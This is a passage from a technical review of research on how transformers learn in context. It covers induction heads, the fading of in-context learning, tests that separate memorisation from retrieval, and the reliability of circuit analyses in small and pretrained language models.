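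The main model had 12 layers and 2.4 million parameters, and was trained on segments from 40,000 systems. The test gave it ten states from each of several new systems, then the label of one of those systems, and it had to predict how that system continued. Six states determine a system, so perfect predictions were possible in principle.

Predictions of the second and later states after the label improved fairly early in training. Predictions of the first state did not improve for more than ten million training sequences, and then their error fell sharply. This drop began after about 15 million sequences with one system in the context and about 25 million with five.

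The label contains all the information needed for both predictions. But once the first state has appeared, the model has another way to continue, because it can check which earlier system would have produced that state. Daniels and colleagues tested which source of information the model used by altering the test sequences:

| Change | First prediction after the label | Later predictions |
|---|---|---|
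| the label belongs to another system in the context | goes wrong once the model has learned to use labels | almost unaffected |
| all systems reach the same state just after the label | accurate | poor |
| the label has not appeared in the sequence before | about zero, as for a new system | accurate until late in training, then much worse |
| a familiar label introduces a new system | follows the label and is wrong | as good as for any new system |

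When the label is misleading, the model's first prediction follows the label and its later ones follow the observed states. If all systems are made to reach the same first observed state, that state no longer helps identify the system, so the second prediction has to rely on the label. With two systems, the error on that prediction was close to 1, compared with about 0.01 normally. The model had learned to use the label for the first prediction but could not use it for the second. It also used the states imperfectly, since its third prediction was still much worse than usual even though two states are enough to identify the system.

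The later predictions still depend somewhat on the label. After about 30 million sequences, the model began to treat a familiar system partly as a new one when its label was unfamiliar. This happened shortly after the model learned to use labels for the first prediction.

The researchers also looked for the two mechanisms in the weights by edge pruning, which removes connections between parts of the network while trying to keep its error low. Of 32,936 connections, they kept a circuit of 200 for the first prediction and one of 40 for the second. The larger circuit had an error of 0.01 on the first prediction and 0.64 on the second, while the smaller one had errors of 0.32 and 0.02. The two circuits shared no connections, but two random sets of these sizes would usually share none either, so the errors are better evidence that the mechanisms are separate.

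This part of the study is less thorough than the tests with altered sequences. Daniels and colleagues pruned with one arrangement of five systems, had no separate data for testing the pruned circuits, and used a model from an earlier training run.

They then checked for the same gap in OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter language model with public checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The prompts gave two translations between Spanish and English, marked only "X:" and "Y:", and asked for a third. Accuracy on the first token of the answer jumped at around 50,000 training steps, while accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. With the labels "Spanish:" and "English:", the gap disappeared, so the earlier checkpoints could start a translation but couldn't identify the task from arbitrary labels. Each accuracy figure comes from 100 prompts.

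Average accuracy over all positions would hide most of this. A model that gets only the first of ten states wrong is 90% accurate, although it has not learned to use the label. When it does learn, the average rises by only ten percentage points, which could look like a minor improvement. Averaging may also help explain the delay. Training minimises the average loss, so a mechanism that works at most positions quickly gets stronger. Daniels and colleagues suggest that this leaves less error to drive the learning of a better mechanism.

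### In-context learning that fades

The same models began to lose some generality late in training. The main model's error on new systems started to rise after about 62 million sequences. The largest model's error on training systems fell below the lowest error achievable from the context alone, which means it had begun to recognise systems from the training set.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found a more complete loss of in-context learning. They used the handwritten-character task described earlier, in a version where the context and the stored labels each always give the answer. They trained for up to 50 million steps, whereas the original experiments had stopped after 500,000. Accuracy on the test of in-context learning rose to a peak and then declined, but the training loss kept falling, so the loss curve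 did not show the decline.

Adding layers did not prevent the decline, but wider models lost the ability more slowly. Using more character classes raised the peak and also slowed the decline. A moderately skewed class distribution delayed both the peak and the decline, but with a very skewed distribution, in-context learning never appeared. The effect occurred with groups of token embeddings from the LLaMA language models as well as with images.

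A penalty on large weights worked best, and at suitable strengths it stopped the decline for as long as the researchers trained the models. However, those models memorised little or nothing in their weights. The penalty also helped when applied only to the feed-forward networks or the image encoder, but not when applied only to attention. This suggests that the decline came from competition with labels stored outside the attention layers.

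### What replaces it

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines the change in more detail in a smaller model, a transformer trained with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. Each input had two characters, each with its label, then a final character from the same class as one of the first two.

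Suppose that character X always had the label 24 in training and Y always had 25. The researchers swapped the labels in the test:

(X, 25, Y, 24, X).

Partway through training, the model mostly answered 25, which follows the pairing in the context, but by the end it answered 24. It used its weights to determine which label belonged to X, then found that label in the context and copied it, which the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning. It had not simply stored the answer, because it did little better than guessing when the correct label was missing from the context.

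In an anchor task, a model like this would find the key item it associates with the anchor, wherever that item appears in the sequence. The output would still come from the context, so attention to the correct answer would not show that the model had stopped using the pairing.

The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch. The researchers took checkpoints from throughout training and replaced their second layers with the final one. Checkpoints from after the initial plateau behaved much as they had before. Replacing the first layer instead made a checkpoint behave like the one that supplied the new layer. The first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The second layer therefore kept its induction heads, but they were now part of a different strategy.

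The two strategies also helped each other. When the labels were random in every sequence, only in-context learning could work, yet the model remained on a plateau. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer of a model that had completed the ordinary run. The second layer of a model partway through training on data that only the stored-label strategy could solve also helped, but one from later in that training did not. Once the stored-label strategy had fully formed, switching to data that allowed both strategies no longer produced in-context learning.

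Singh and colleagues summarise this in a small mathematical model with the loss

(‖a₀⊗b₀⊗c₀ − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d₀⊗b₀⊗c₀ − d⊗b⊗c‖² + κ‖a⊗d‖².

The vector a represents the first layer's contribution to in-context learning, and d represents its contribution to the stored-label strategy. Both strategies share the second layer, represented by b and c. The subscript 0 marks the target values, and ⊗ means all products of the vectors' entries. Because a has fewer entries than d, it is faster to learn. But if μ is positive, in-context learning alone can't bring the loss to zero, so d keeps growing. The last term penalises having both a and d, and eventually a shrinks back to zero. If μ were zero, in-context learning would last.

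### Why stored answers can win

A stored label could be better than in-context learning even though in-context learning could fully solve the training task. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this is because some attention always goes to the wrong positions, so the match is never perfect. The 2025 study adds that images of the same character vary, so the model has to match two different drawings when it learns in context, while the stored label is always the same.

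When the researchers tested this by putting the exact query image into the context, in-context learning lasted in both the two-layer model and a 12-layer model with feed-forward networks.

The analysis by Bryan Chan and colleagues, in which a gate chooses between an in-context and an in-weights predictor, gives a more general reason. A predictor that stores a separate answer for each input improves with every example of that input. With C possible labels and *n* examples, its excess loss is roughly

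((C − 1)/2) · (log n)/n.

The in-context predictor's loss has a lower limit that depends on how many irrelevant labels the context contains. In one plotted case, with ten possible labels and one irrelevant label among eight, this limit is about 0.028. The formula for the loss when predicting from weights falls below that value after roughly 1,100 examples of an input. A rare input takes longer to reach that count, so the model should keep using the context for it after it has begun to answer common inputs from its weights.

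Their experiments with two-layer transformers mostly followed this pattern. In-context learning faded sooner for common classes than for rare ones, and for a period the model used both methods. In-context learning did not fade at all when the inputs were noisier, which made stored answers less reliable. They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live. Before fine-tuning, the model always used the city given in the prompt, but afterwards it sometimes gave the memorised city.

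Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this theory doesn't fully explain fading when both predictors can reach the same accuracy. But the exact-image experiment suggests that the two predictors were not quite equally good in the character task.

A model gains less by abandoning retrieval in the reading comprehension task. The query exactly copies the earlier anchor, and each anchor has a new random item in every sequence, so there is no fixed pairing to memorise. Repeated training on a small dataset could still favour memorising. In the Markov-chain experiments, some models similarly learned to count first and later memorised the chains. The loss of matching on random embeddings probably had a different cause, a growing reliance on trained embeddings.

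### Grokking is the reverse order

In grokking, a model first fits its training data and only much later begins to do well on new cases. Singh and colleagues describe the fading of in-context learning as, in a sense, the opposite. The late rise in accuracy on the missing anchor pair was a milder form of the delay seen in grokking.

The studies above suggest that the order depends on which solution forms faster and which has the lower loss, including any penalty on large weights, after long training.

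| Forms faster | Lower loss in the end | Likely course of training |
|---|---|---|
| general procedure | general procedure | generalises and continues to do so |
| general procedure | stored answers | generalises, then loses the ability |
| stored answers | general procedure | memorises, then groks |
| stored answers | stored answers | memorises throughout |

A weight penalty favours solutions that need smaller weights, so it can help the general procedure only if that procedure needs smaller weights than the alternatives. Researchers have linked such penalties to grokking. In the character task, a penalty preserved in-context learning, which suggests that the general procedure needed smaller weights there too. In the experiments with invented nouns and adjectives, however, it did not preserve the ability to handle new tokens.

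The table also assumes that training can still move a model from one solution to the other, but the two-layer model never developed in-context learning once its stored-label strategy was complete. In such cases, the solution that forms first may last even if the other would have had a lower loss.

### What the final checkpoint leaves open

Testing the final checkpoint can show how a model behaves when training ends. If the model handles a held-out anchor correctly across many sequences, that is evidence that it generalises, whatever happened earlier. If it fails, it may never have learned the general procedure, may have learned it and then lost it, or may have needed more training. The final training loss can't distinguish these cases, because training loss can fall while the model is losing the procedure.

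Examining the final weights isn't enough either. At the end of training, the two-layer model's second layer was almost the same as when the model was using the context, so someone who examined only that layer could have concluded that the model still used it. To find out when the procedure appeared and whether it faded, researchers need to run the same tests on checkpoints from throughout training. In the two-layer model, the two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, so researchers who saved a checkpoint only every 20 million sequences could have missed the change almost entirely.

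## Which tests separate memorising, retrieval and a general rule?

A high score is evidence of a general rule only if a model without that rule would have scored lower. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues point out that researchers often don't check this. These researchers conclude that a model has learned a rule because the rule describes the task and the model succeeds at it.

In anchor tasks, a researcher can often use simple arithmetic to work out in advance what a positional shortcut or a list of trained anchors would score on a set of sequences. The researcher can then choose sequences on which those scores are low.

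### Tests of the model's answers

The table lists seven tests, roughly from the easiest to run to the strongest. They are meant for a model that gets nearly all ordinary sequences right, since otherwise a failure could just mean that the model hasn't learned the task. Most need planning before training, because a token used as an anchor in training can't be a held-out anchor later.

| Test | What passes | What fails | What can mislead |
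|---|---|---|---|
| New sequences of the same kind | everything except storing whole sequences | storing whole sequences | most anchor-item pairs are already familiar |
| New positions and gaps | both kinds of retrieval | positional shortcut | positions or lengths that never occurred in training |
| New anchor-item pairs | both kinds of retrieval | stored pairs | answers that are rare in training |
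| Familiar tokens as new anchors | anchor-general retrieval | anchor-specific retrieval | the model may sort tokens into anchors and items |
| Wholly new tokens as anchors | anchor-general retrieval, if the embeddings are usable | anchor-specific retrieval | untrained or nearly identical embeddings |
| New combinations of anchors | composed operations | a stored result for each pair | a trained pair with the same result |
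| Conflict sequences | each solution gives its own answer | no pass or fail | the model may behave differently on ordinary sequences |

A new random sequence rarely tests an anchor-item pair that was absent from training. The reading comprehension task has 8 × 81 = 648 possible pairs, and Zhang and colleagues train on 1,000 sequences with four pairs each. If the pairs were sampled evenly at random, only about 0.2% would be missing from the training data, although about 21% would never be the queried pair. To test new pairs, the researcher has to withhold some deliberately.

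A split can also introduce a cue. Suppose reading comprehension uses the same remainders as the single-anchor task, where the number *x* can't be the key item in place *i* during training if x mod 8 = i − 2. The items are in places 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the withheld remainders are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and every correct test answer is even. In training, an even number in its withheld place is always noise. A model could learn to avoid such items and then do badly on the test for a reason that has little to do with retrieval. Keeping these combinations out of the training sequences altogether, even as noise, would remove the cue.

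When a test moves the anchor tokens, it is safest to use positions and sequence lengths that occurred in training. If the test sequences are longer, the model may fail because the vectors for the extra positions were not trained.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish generalisation on data, where the model has learned the anchors' operations but was not trained on the particular cases, from generalisation on tasks, where a combination of anchors is new. Every individual anchor in both tests appeared in training, so the tests cannot show whether the model learned a list of trained anchors or a general matching rule.

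### A worked example with new anchors

In the reading-comprehension task, each sequence contains four anchor-item pairs and a query, and the items come from 81 numbers. The table gives calculated baselines, not experimental results, for sequences in which the query is always a new anchor, meaning one that was absent from training or appeared there only in another role. The four items in a sequence are all different. Allowing repeats would raise the scores below 100%, except the one for blind guessing, by less than one percentage point.

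| Strategy | Only the queried anchor is new | Two new anchors | Four new anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| guess any of the 81 items | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| copy any item in the sequence | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| return the item after an unfamiliar anchor | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| match the query to its earlier copy | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing with one new anchor isn't enough, because a model can answer correctly by choosing the number after the unfamiliar anchor. In (5, 36, 8, 81, 7, 22, 1, 64, 8), the 8 is the only anchor the model hasn't trained on, so it can return 81 without comparing the query with anything. In (5, 36, 8, 81, 9, 22, 1, 64, 8), the 9 is also new, so this strategy doesn't determine whether to return 81 or 22.

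When 47 is moved from the items to the anchors, it still stands out if every other anchor is a number from 1 to 7, even though the model was trained on that token. Several familiar items should therefore serve as anchors in the same sequence.

A perfect matching rule would also score 100%, 50% and 25% if the new tokens had identical embeddings, so the researcher should check before the test that the embeddings differ clearly. Tokens that have served as items are the easiest choice, because training has usually kept their embeddings distinct.

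A control test queries a familiar anchor and makes the other three new. Anchor-specific retrieval should still succeed. If the model fails, the new tokens are disrupting it even though it doesn't need to look them up, so its failure on new queries is hard to interpret.

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues warn that a model may respond correctly to a new token only because its embedding resembles a familiar one. In an anchor task, a head that detects 7 might also respond to 8 because their embeddings are similar. To rule this out, the researcher can put the new anchor in the same sequence as the trained anchor with the closest embedding. A head that relies on similarity would then have trouble distinguishing them.

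A partial success needs a baseline too. If a model matches correctly on a fraction *q* of the sequences and otherwise copies a random item from the four, its accuracy is

q + (1 − q)/4.

A score of 40% then means the model matches correctly on only 20% of the sequences, even though 40% is more than 30 times the score for blind guessing.

### Sequences on which the solutions disagree

When a model fails a test, we often can't tell what it did instead. Conflict sequences help because each solution predicts a different answer. For example, in the careless training set, the query always repeated the third anchor. If a test query repeats the second anchor, a model that learned matching should give the answer that goes with the second anchor, while one that learned the positional shortcut should give the answer that goes with the third. The researcher counts how often the model gives each of these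 answers, and counts all other answers separately.

The two conflicts described earlier worked the same way. One model subtracted six instead of ten from the key item, which showed that it was copying the mirror pair. T5's near-zero scores on switched letter sets showed that it was consistently applying a wrong rule.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that closely matches the choice between memorising and retrieving. A cue at the start of the sequence determines which of two rules the model must follow. Under one cue, the model must return the token that followed the query's earlier occurrence. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the sequence and answer from a fixed table memorised in training. Two sequences that differ only in the cue can therefore have different correct answers. The researchers scored each correct answer against the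 one the other rule would give, so an error shows that the model favoured the wrong rule.

Seven of ten four-layer transformers that differed only in their random starts learned both rules, with at least 99% accuracy on new sequences under each cue. The same small model can therefore contain both a retrieval procedure and a memorised table, so it would be a mistake to ask which of the two it has learned.

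A conflict test shows which solution the model follows when the two give different answers, but the other may still contribute on ordinary sequences, where both give the same answer. Conflict sequences are also unusual, and a model may treat unusual input differently. It is therefore better to use several forms of conflict. To test position against matching, the researcher could vary which anchor the query repeats, how long the gaps are and which items are in the sequence.

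### Attention patterns and probes

Checking a model's answers can show that it handles new anchors, but not how. The attention pattern is the easiest thing to examine inside the model. In (5, 47, 2, 81, 7, 36, 1, 64, 7), an induction head at the final 7 should attend mainly to the 36, which follows the earlier 7.

A head that always attends to the sixth place would produce the same pattern. So would one that attends to the 36 because the weights associate it with the 7, as in the two-layer model whose in-context learning faded. The attention weights also don't show what the head writes, and later layers may not use it. The pattern is more informative if the attention moves to the right place when the researcher changes the query or rearranges the pairs, but it still doesn't prove that the model uses the head.

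A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property of the input, such as which token came just before a given position, from a model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it, or may use it for something else. In the Markov-chain experiments, for example, a probe for the previous state could succeed in either the memorising or the generalising circuit. A probe that reads the correct answer from the last position would succeed in almost any accurate model, however the model found the answer.

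*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes shared guidelines for reviewing mechanistic interpretability research. It warns that researchers who use probes can mistake correlation for causation, and it recommends following a probe with an intervention.

### Removing heads

Ablation tests whether a model needs an attention head by removing that head's contribution. Researchers usually replace the head's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on a different input. If accuracy falls to chance, the model's performance on the task depends on that head. The head may not do the matching itself, because a head that supplies position information could be just as necessary.

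Removing one head often barely changes accuracy, and that result is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 12 heads per layer and found that the second-layer heads all broadcast, with very similar attention patterns. If each of those heads added one point to the correct token's lead over its rivals, removing any one of them would leave a lead of 11 points and the answer would stay the same. Someone who removed the heads one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

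Backup heads make the results of removing a head harder to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work on pretrained models in which other heads contributed more after researchers removed an important one. Removing groups of similar heads makes it less likely that researchers will miss this redundancy, but removing too many would damage almost any model.

Removing a head can be similarly misleading when a model has a mixed circuit, such as a matching head and a positional shortcut. On ordinary sequences where both give the right answer, removing the matching head doesn't change the answer, because the shortcut still works. On conflict sequences, where the two give different answers, removing the head should change the answer from the matched item to the one in the usual position.

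Bayat Makou and colleagues used a stricter check on the seven models that had learned both rules. A model passed if removing all the attention heads in three of its four layers impaired copying but not recall of the memorised table, and removing the feed-forward networks in the same layers did the opposite. Six of the seven passed. General damage can't explain these results, because each removal spared one of the two abilities. The check removes whole groups of components, so it doesn't show which heads did the matching.

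### Patching one run into another

Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. It can test a specific claim about a circuit. Suppose a model appears to solve reading comprehension with an induction circuit, and the researcher runs it on two sequences that differ only in the order of two anchors:

- run A: (5, 47, 2, 81, 7, 36, 1, 64, 7), answer 36
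- run B: (5, 47, 7, 81, 2, 36, 1, 64, 7), answer 81

In run A, the previous-token head should copy the 2 to the position of the 81 and the 7 to the position of the 36. In run B, it should do the reverse. The researcher takes the head's output at these two positions in run B and inserts it into run A. The tokens in run A stay the same, but the copies now pair the 7 with the 81. If the model uses these copies to match the query, its answer should change from 36 to 81, whereas a positional shortcut would still give 36.

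As a control, the researcher can take the copies from a run that swaps the 5 and the 1. The query is still 7, so the answer should remain 36. Repeating the experiment with trained and held-out anchors would show whether the same step works for both.

The result of patching depends on which second sequence the researcher chooses, so *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* advises using several kinds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, adds that a copied vector may not fit its new context, and that redundant circuits can again hide an effect. It describes evidence as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effects also occur on held-out examples. Zhang and colleagues used such a replacement when they substituted an exact one-place shift for the learned attention.

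Even a successful patch can point to the wrong mechanism. Suppose an internal vector has three numbers (h₁, h₂, h₃) and the output is h₂ + h₃. In normal runs, h₁ and h₃ both equal some quantity *x*, while h₂ is always zero. The output is then *x*, and it comes entirely from h₃. Now patch only the part of the vector that lies along

v = (1, 1, 0)/√2,

from a run with x = 4 into a run with x = 0. The vector changes from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 0), and the output rises from 0 to 2. It looks as if the model uses this direction. But nothing reads h₁, and h₂ never changes in a normal run. The patch has moved information from a number the model ignores into a pathway that is normally inactive.

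*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, builds a counterexample around the same direction and concludes that an intervention can succeed without revealing how the unmodified model works. This also happens in practice. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes earlier research that traced apparently causal patching results to dormant pathways. Patching a head's whole output, as in the example with runs A and B, avoids choosing an artificial direction but can still combine vectors that never occur together in normal runs.

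### Matching scores for trained and held-out anchors

The weights offer another way to look for a list of trained anchors. In the notation used above for the copying circuit, e_aᵀ W e_b measures how well the query *a* matches a copied token *b*. For each anchor, the researcher can compute the margin

m(a) = e_aᵀ W e_a − max e_aᵀ W e_b, over all other anchors b,

and then average it separately over trained anchors, familiar tokens in a new role and wholly new tokens. If only the trained anchors have a large margin, the head has something like a list. If all the groups have similar margins, it matches more generally.

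A single average over the vocabulary can hide the difference between memorising and learning a general rule. If 96 tokens served as anchors in training and four did not, the share of tokens that best match their own copy could be 96% even if all four held-out tokens fail.

The size of the margin matters as well as its sign. Suppose a held-out anchor scores 0.05 with its own copy and zero with everything else. It passes a test that checks only which match scores highest. But with nine positions, the head would give the correct one about 12% of its attention, compared with 11% if it spread its attention evenly.

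These scores come from the weights alone and leave out the feed-forward networks, any rescaling of the vectors and the contributions of other heads. They are best used to predict how the model will behave on held-out anchors. If the margin is near zero and the model still answers correctly, it must be finding the item in another way.

### How reliable are claims about circuits?

Researchers often find circuits with automated methods that remove connections between components, or estimate the effect of removing them, and keep the connections that seem to matter. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit found this way is a statistical estimate and that researchers should report how stable it is. They found that small changes in the data or the settings can produce very different circuits.

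Circuits can differ even when the underlying mechanism is the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five pretrained models on a copying task, using words of different frequencies. In the largest model, three circuits from words of similar frequency shared only 21% to 27% of their connections. Yet circuits from one sample of words worked about as well on another sample. The extraction method had apparently selected different connections from the same redundant computation.

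The researchers then ran the same procedure on the six models with separate routes for copying and recall. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections on average, while circuits for different rules shared 21%, not far above the 14% expected from their sizes alone. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect a difference between mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

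The way researchers score a circuit also affects how complete it looks. They can keep only the selected connections, or every connection that leaves a selected component. In the largest pretrained model, the accuracy of a shared core circuit was 85 percentage points higher with the second method than with the first.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives a more pessimistic picture. Mahale varied seven analysis choices, all taken from published software, on a single model (GPT-2 small) and a single task. He summarised each resulting circuit by its size and whether it lay mostly in early, middle or late layers. The summaries differed for 73% of pairs of analyses. The most common summary, from 41% of the analyses, placed the circuit mainly in early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, placed it mainly in late ones.

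That 73% includes disagreements about size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, the disagreement fell to 27%, which is lower than for random circuits but still substantial. Unlike those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, his circuits also differed in function, perhaps partly because a third of them contained just ten of the model's 32,491 connections. Another difference is that Mahale changed the analysis, while Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly changed the input.

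Small models have fewer possible circuits, but different circuits can still reproduce the same behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite an earlier study of small networks trained on logical functions, in which many circuits did so perfectly. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that an explanation can look accurate on the data used to find it and fail elsewhere. For an anchor task, it would make sense to extract the circuit several times, keep the connections that recur and test them on sequences not used in the search.

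Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Patching, for example, assumes that the circuit includes all the relevant pathways and that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They chose the papers by hand, so this doesn't show how common the omission is. Their summary, "Validation is not identification", also applies to anchor tasks, because a circuit can reproduce every correct answer without being the one the model normally uses.

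### Seeds, sample size and selection

Models with identical settings can learn different solutions from different random starts. Three of the ten models trained on the two-rule task didn't learn both rules, so a researcher who had trained only one might have drawn the wrong conclusion about the architecture. If five out of five runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. If ten out of ten succeed, it could be as high as 26%.

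Researchers need several held-out anchors and should change which ones they withhold between runs. Adding test sequences makes the score for one model more precise, from about ±10 percentage points with 100 sequences to ±3 with 1,000 when the true accuracy is 50%, but a thousand sequences with the same held-out anchor still test only one anchor.

Searching many components creates false discoveries. Suppose a model has four layers of four heads, and none of the 16 heads matters. If each has an independent 5% chance of appearing important, there is a 56% chance that at least one will. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* warns that ordinary estimates can mislead when researchers scan many candidates and refine their ideas as they go. Remeasuring a selected head's effect on fresh sequences is a simple safeguard.

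Choosing the training settings by their score on the final test causes the same problem. Suppose a researcher tries nine learning rates, and each has a 20% chance of producing a model that passes. At least one will pass 87% of the time, so reporting only the best would make an unreliable result look dependable. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues avoided this by choosing the version of T5 with the lowest loss on ordinary evaluation data before they tested it on new or switched letters.

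That choice has a drawback, because ordinary data can't distinguish a general procedure from a shortcut that works equally well. A researcher who wants to tune for generality could use one group of held-out anchors to choose the settings and another for the final test. The results should then include every run with the chosen settings, not just the successful ones.

Reports should also break down the wrong answers. In reading comprehension, a wrong answer might be the item after another new anchor, the item after a familiar anchor, an anchor, or a number that isn't in the sequence. Two models could both score 50% on sequences with two new anchors but make different errors. If one always errs by returning the item after the other new anchor, it probably recognises that the two anchors are unfamiliar but can't tell them apart. If the other's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong items,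 then by the formula above, it probably matches correctly on a third of the sequences and picks an item at random on the rest.

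## Do the findings from small models hold in pretrained language models?

Some of the findings from small models hold in pretrained language models. Pretrained language models contain induction heads, and removing these heads badly damages a model's ability to repeat arbitrary sequences. But larger models rely mainly on other heads when they learn a task from examples in the prompt. Testing pretrained models on new anchors is also hard, because they were trained on nearly every token in their vocabulary.

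### The original claim

Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Their looser definition covers more than literal copying, and includes heads that find something earlier in the text similar to the current token and predict something similar to what came next. Such a head could, for example, translate a sentence word by word.

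"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) studied 34 transformers and removed individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In these models, the gap opened abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time also changed when the gap opened.

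Olsson and colleagues also rated the strength of their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They considered it strong and causal for small models without feed-forward networks, medium but still causal for small models with them, and medium and only correlational for large models.

Removing most of the other heads appeared to increase in-context learning, as Olsson and colleagues measured it. They suggest that the score rose because these removals made the model worse at ordinary prediction, which left more tokens for the context to help with.

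### Few-shot tasks depend on other heads

In-context learning can also mean, more narrowly, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared how much this ability depends on induction heads and on function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

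To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The more this helped the model give the correct answer, the higher the head's score.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But heads that score very high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, so removing the strongest induction heads can also remove heads that represent tasks. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse.

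In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. On the measure from 2022, however, induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement with the earlier work therefore comes from using the same name for two different abilities.

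This doesn't show that large models look up anchors in some other way. In a typical few-shot task, such as giving the opposite of a word, literal matching can't find the answer because that word has no earlier copy in the prompt, whereas in reading comprehension the query always has one. Sparing the function-vector heads also spares any of them that also do literal matching.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

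In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about seven or eight billion parameters and found evidence for the looser kind of copying, but mostly in different heads from those that copy literally. These models split many words into several tokens, so "waxwing" might become "w", "ax" and "wing". A token induction head attends to the next token to be copied, while a concept induction head attends to the end of the next word, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word.

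The researchers gave the models lists of ten words followed by the same words in another form, and removed heads of each kind. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| copy random tokens | fails | unaffected |
| copy English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | unaffected | much worse |

The model can copy English words in two ways, so it can still copy them when either way is disabled. Song and colleagues, as described earlier, also found that removing induction heads hurt performance most on tasks with arbitrary symbols.

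When 32 token heads (about 3% of its heads) were removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. After the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same meaning.

Patching gave further evidence that concept heads transmit meaning. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a run that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

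The two kinds of copying aren't fully separate. The separation was weaker for single-token words, some heads do both kinds, and removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b. But literal copying is the kind relevant to anchor tasks with arbitrary tokens, and to do it, the large models do depend on heads like those in small models.

### One repeated word in a long list

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave pretrained models something very close to an anchor task. They listed 500 common English words in random order and then repeated the word from the middle of the list. An induction head should predict the word that followed it the first time. The table shows the average probability of that word over 5,000 shuffled lists, before and after the researchers removed 100 heads:

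| Model, before instruction tuning | All heads | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 7.1% | 0.21% | 0.48% |

These probabilities are very low. Only Gemma did better than the 0.2% expected from picking one of the 500 listed words at random. In Qwen and Gemma, the correct word got a higher probability than the other words in the list, and removing induction heads greatly reduced this advantage. Removing random heads made the correct word more likely in three of the models, perhaps because some of those heads normally work against copying. But in Gemma, removing random heads also eliminated most of the advantage, so that model is weaker evidence that induction heads specifically are responsible.

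Llama may be able to do the task despite its near-zero score. In another experiment, the prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model had to copy the last list. After recalling a letter, the instruction-tuned Llama moved on to the correct next letter 98% of the time. This fell to 28% when Bajaj and colleagues removed 50 induction heads, and to 90% when they removed 50 random heads. The instruction-tuned Qwen fell from 97% to zero without 50 induction heads, but scored 100% without 50 random ones. Removing 100 random heads also reduced Qwen's score to zero, so the comparison is informative only while the rest of the model still works.

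This version is harder than a single lookup because the model has to use the right list as well as the right letter. Each list uses 14 of the same 25 letters, so a letter in the last list has already appeared about ten times in the earlier lists and their copies, usually followed by a different letter.

Unlike a small model trained on one anchor task, a pretrained model must infer from the prompt which task to perform. Gemma had the strongest tendency to continue the long list but did not reliably learn to copy the short ones. A model's score on a bare anchor sequence may therefore be a poor measure of its ability to retrieve.

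### Rules about arbitrary tokens

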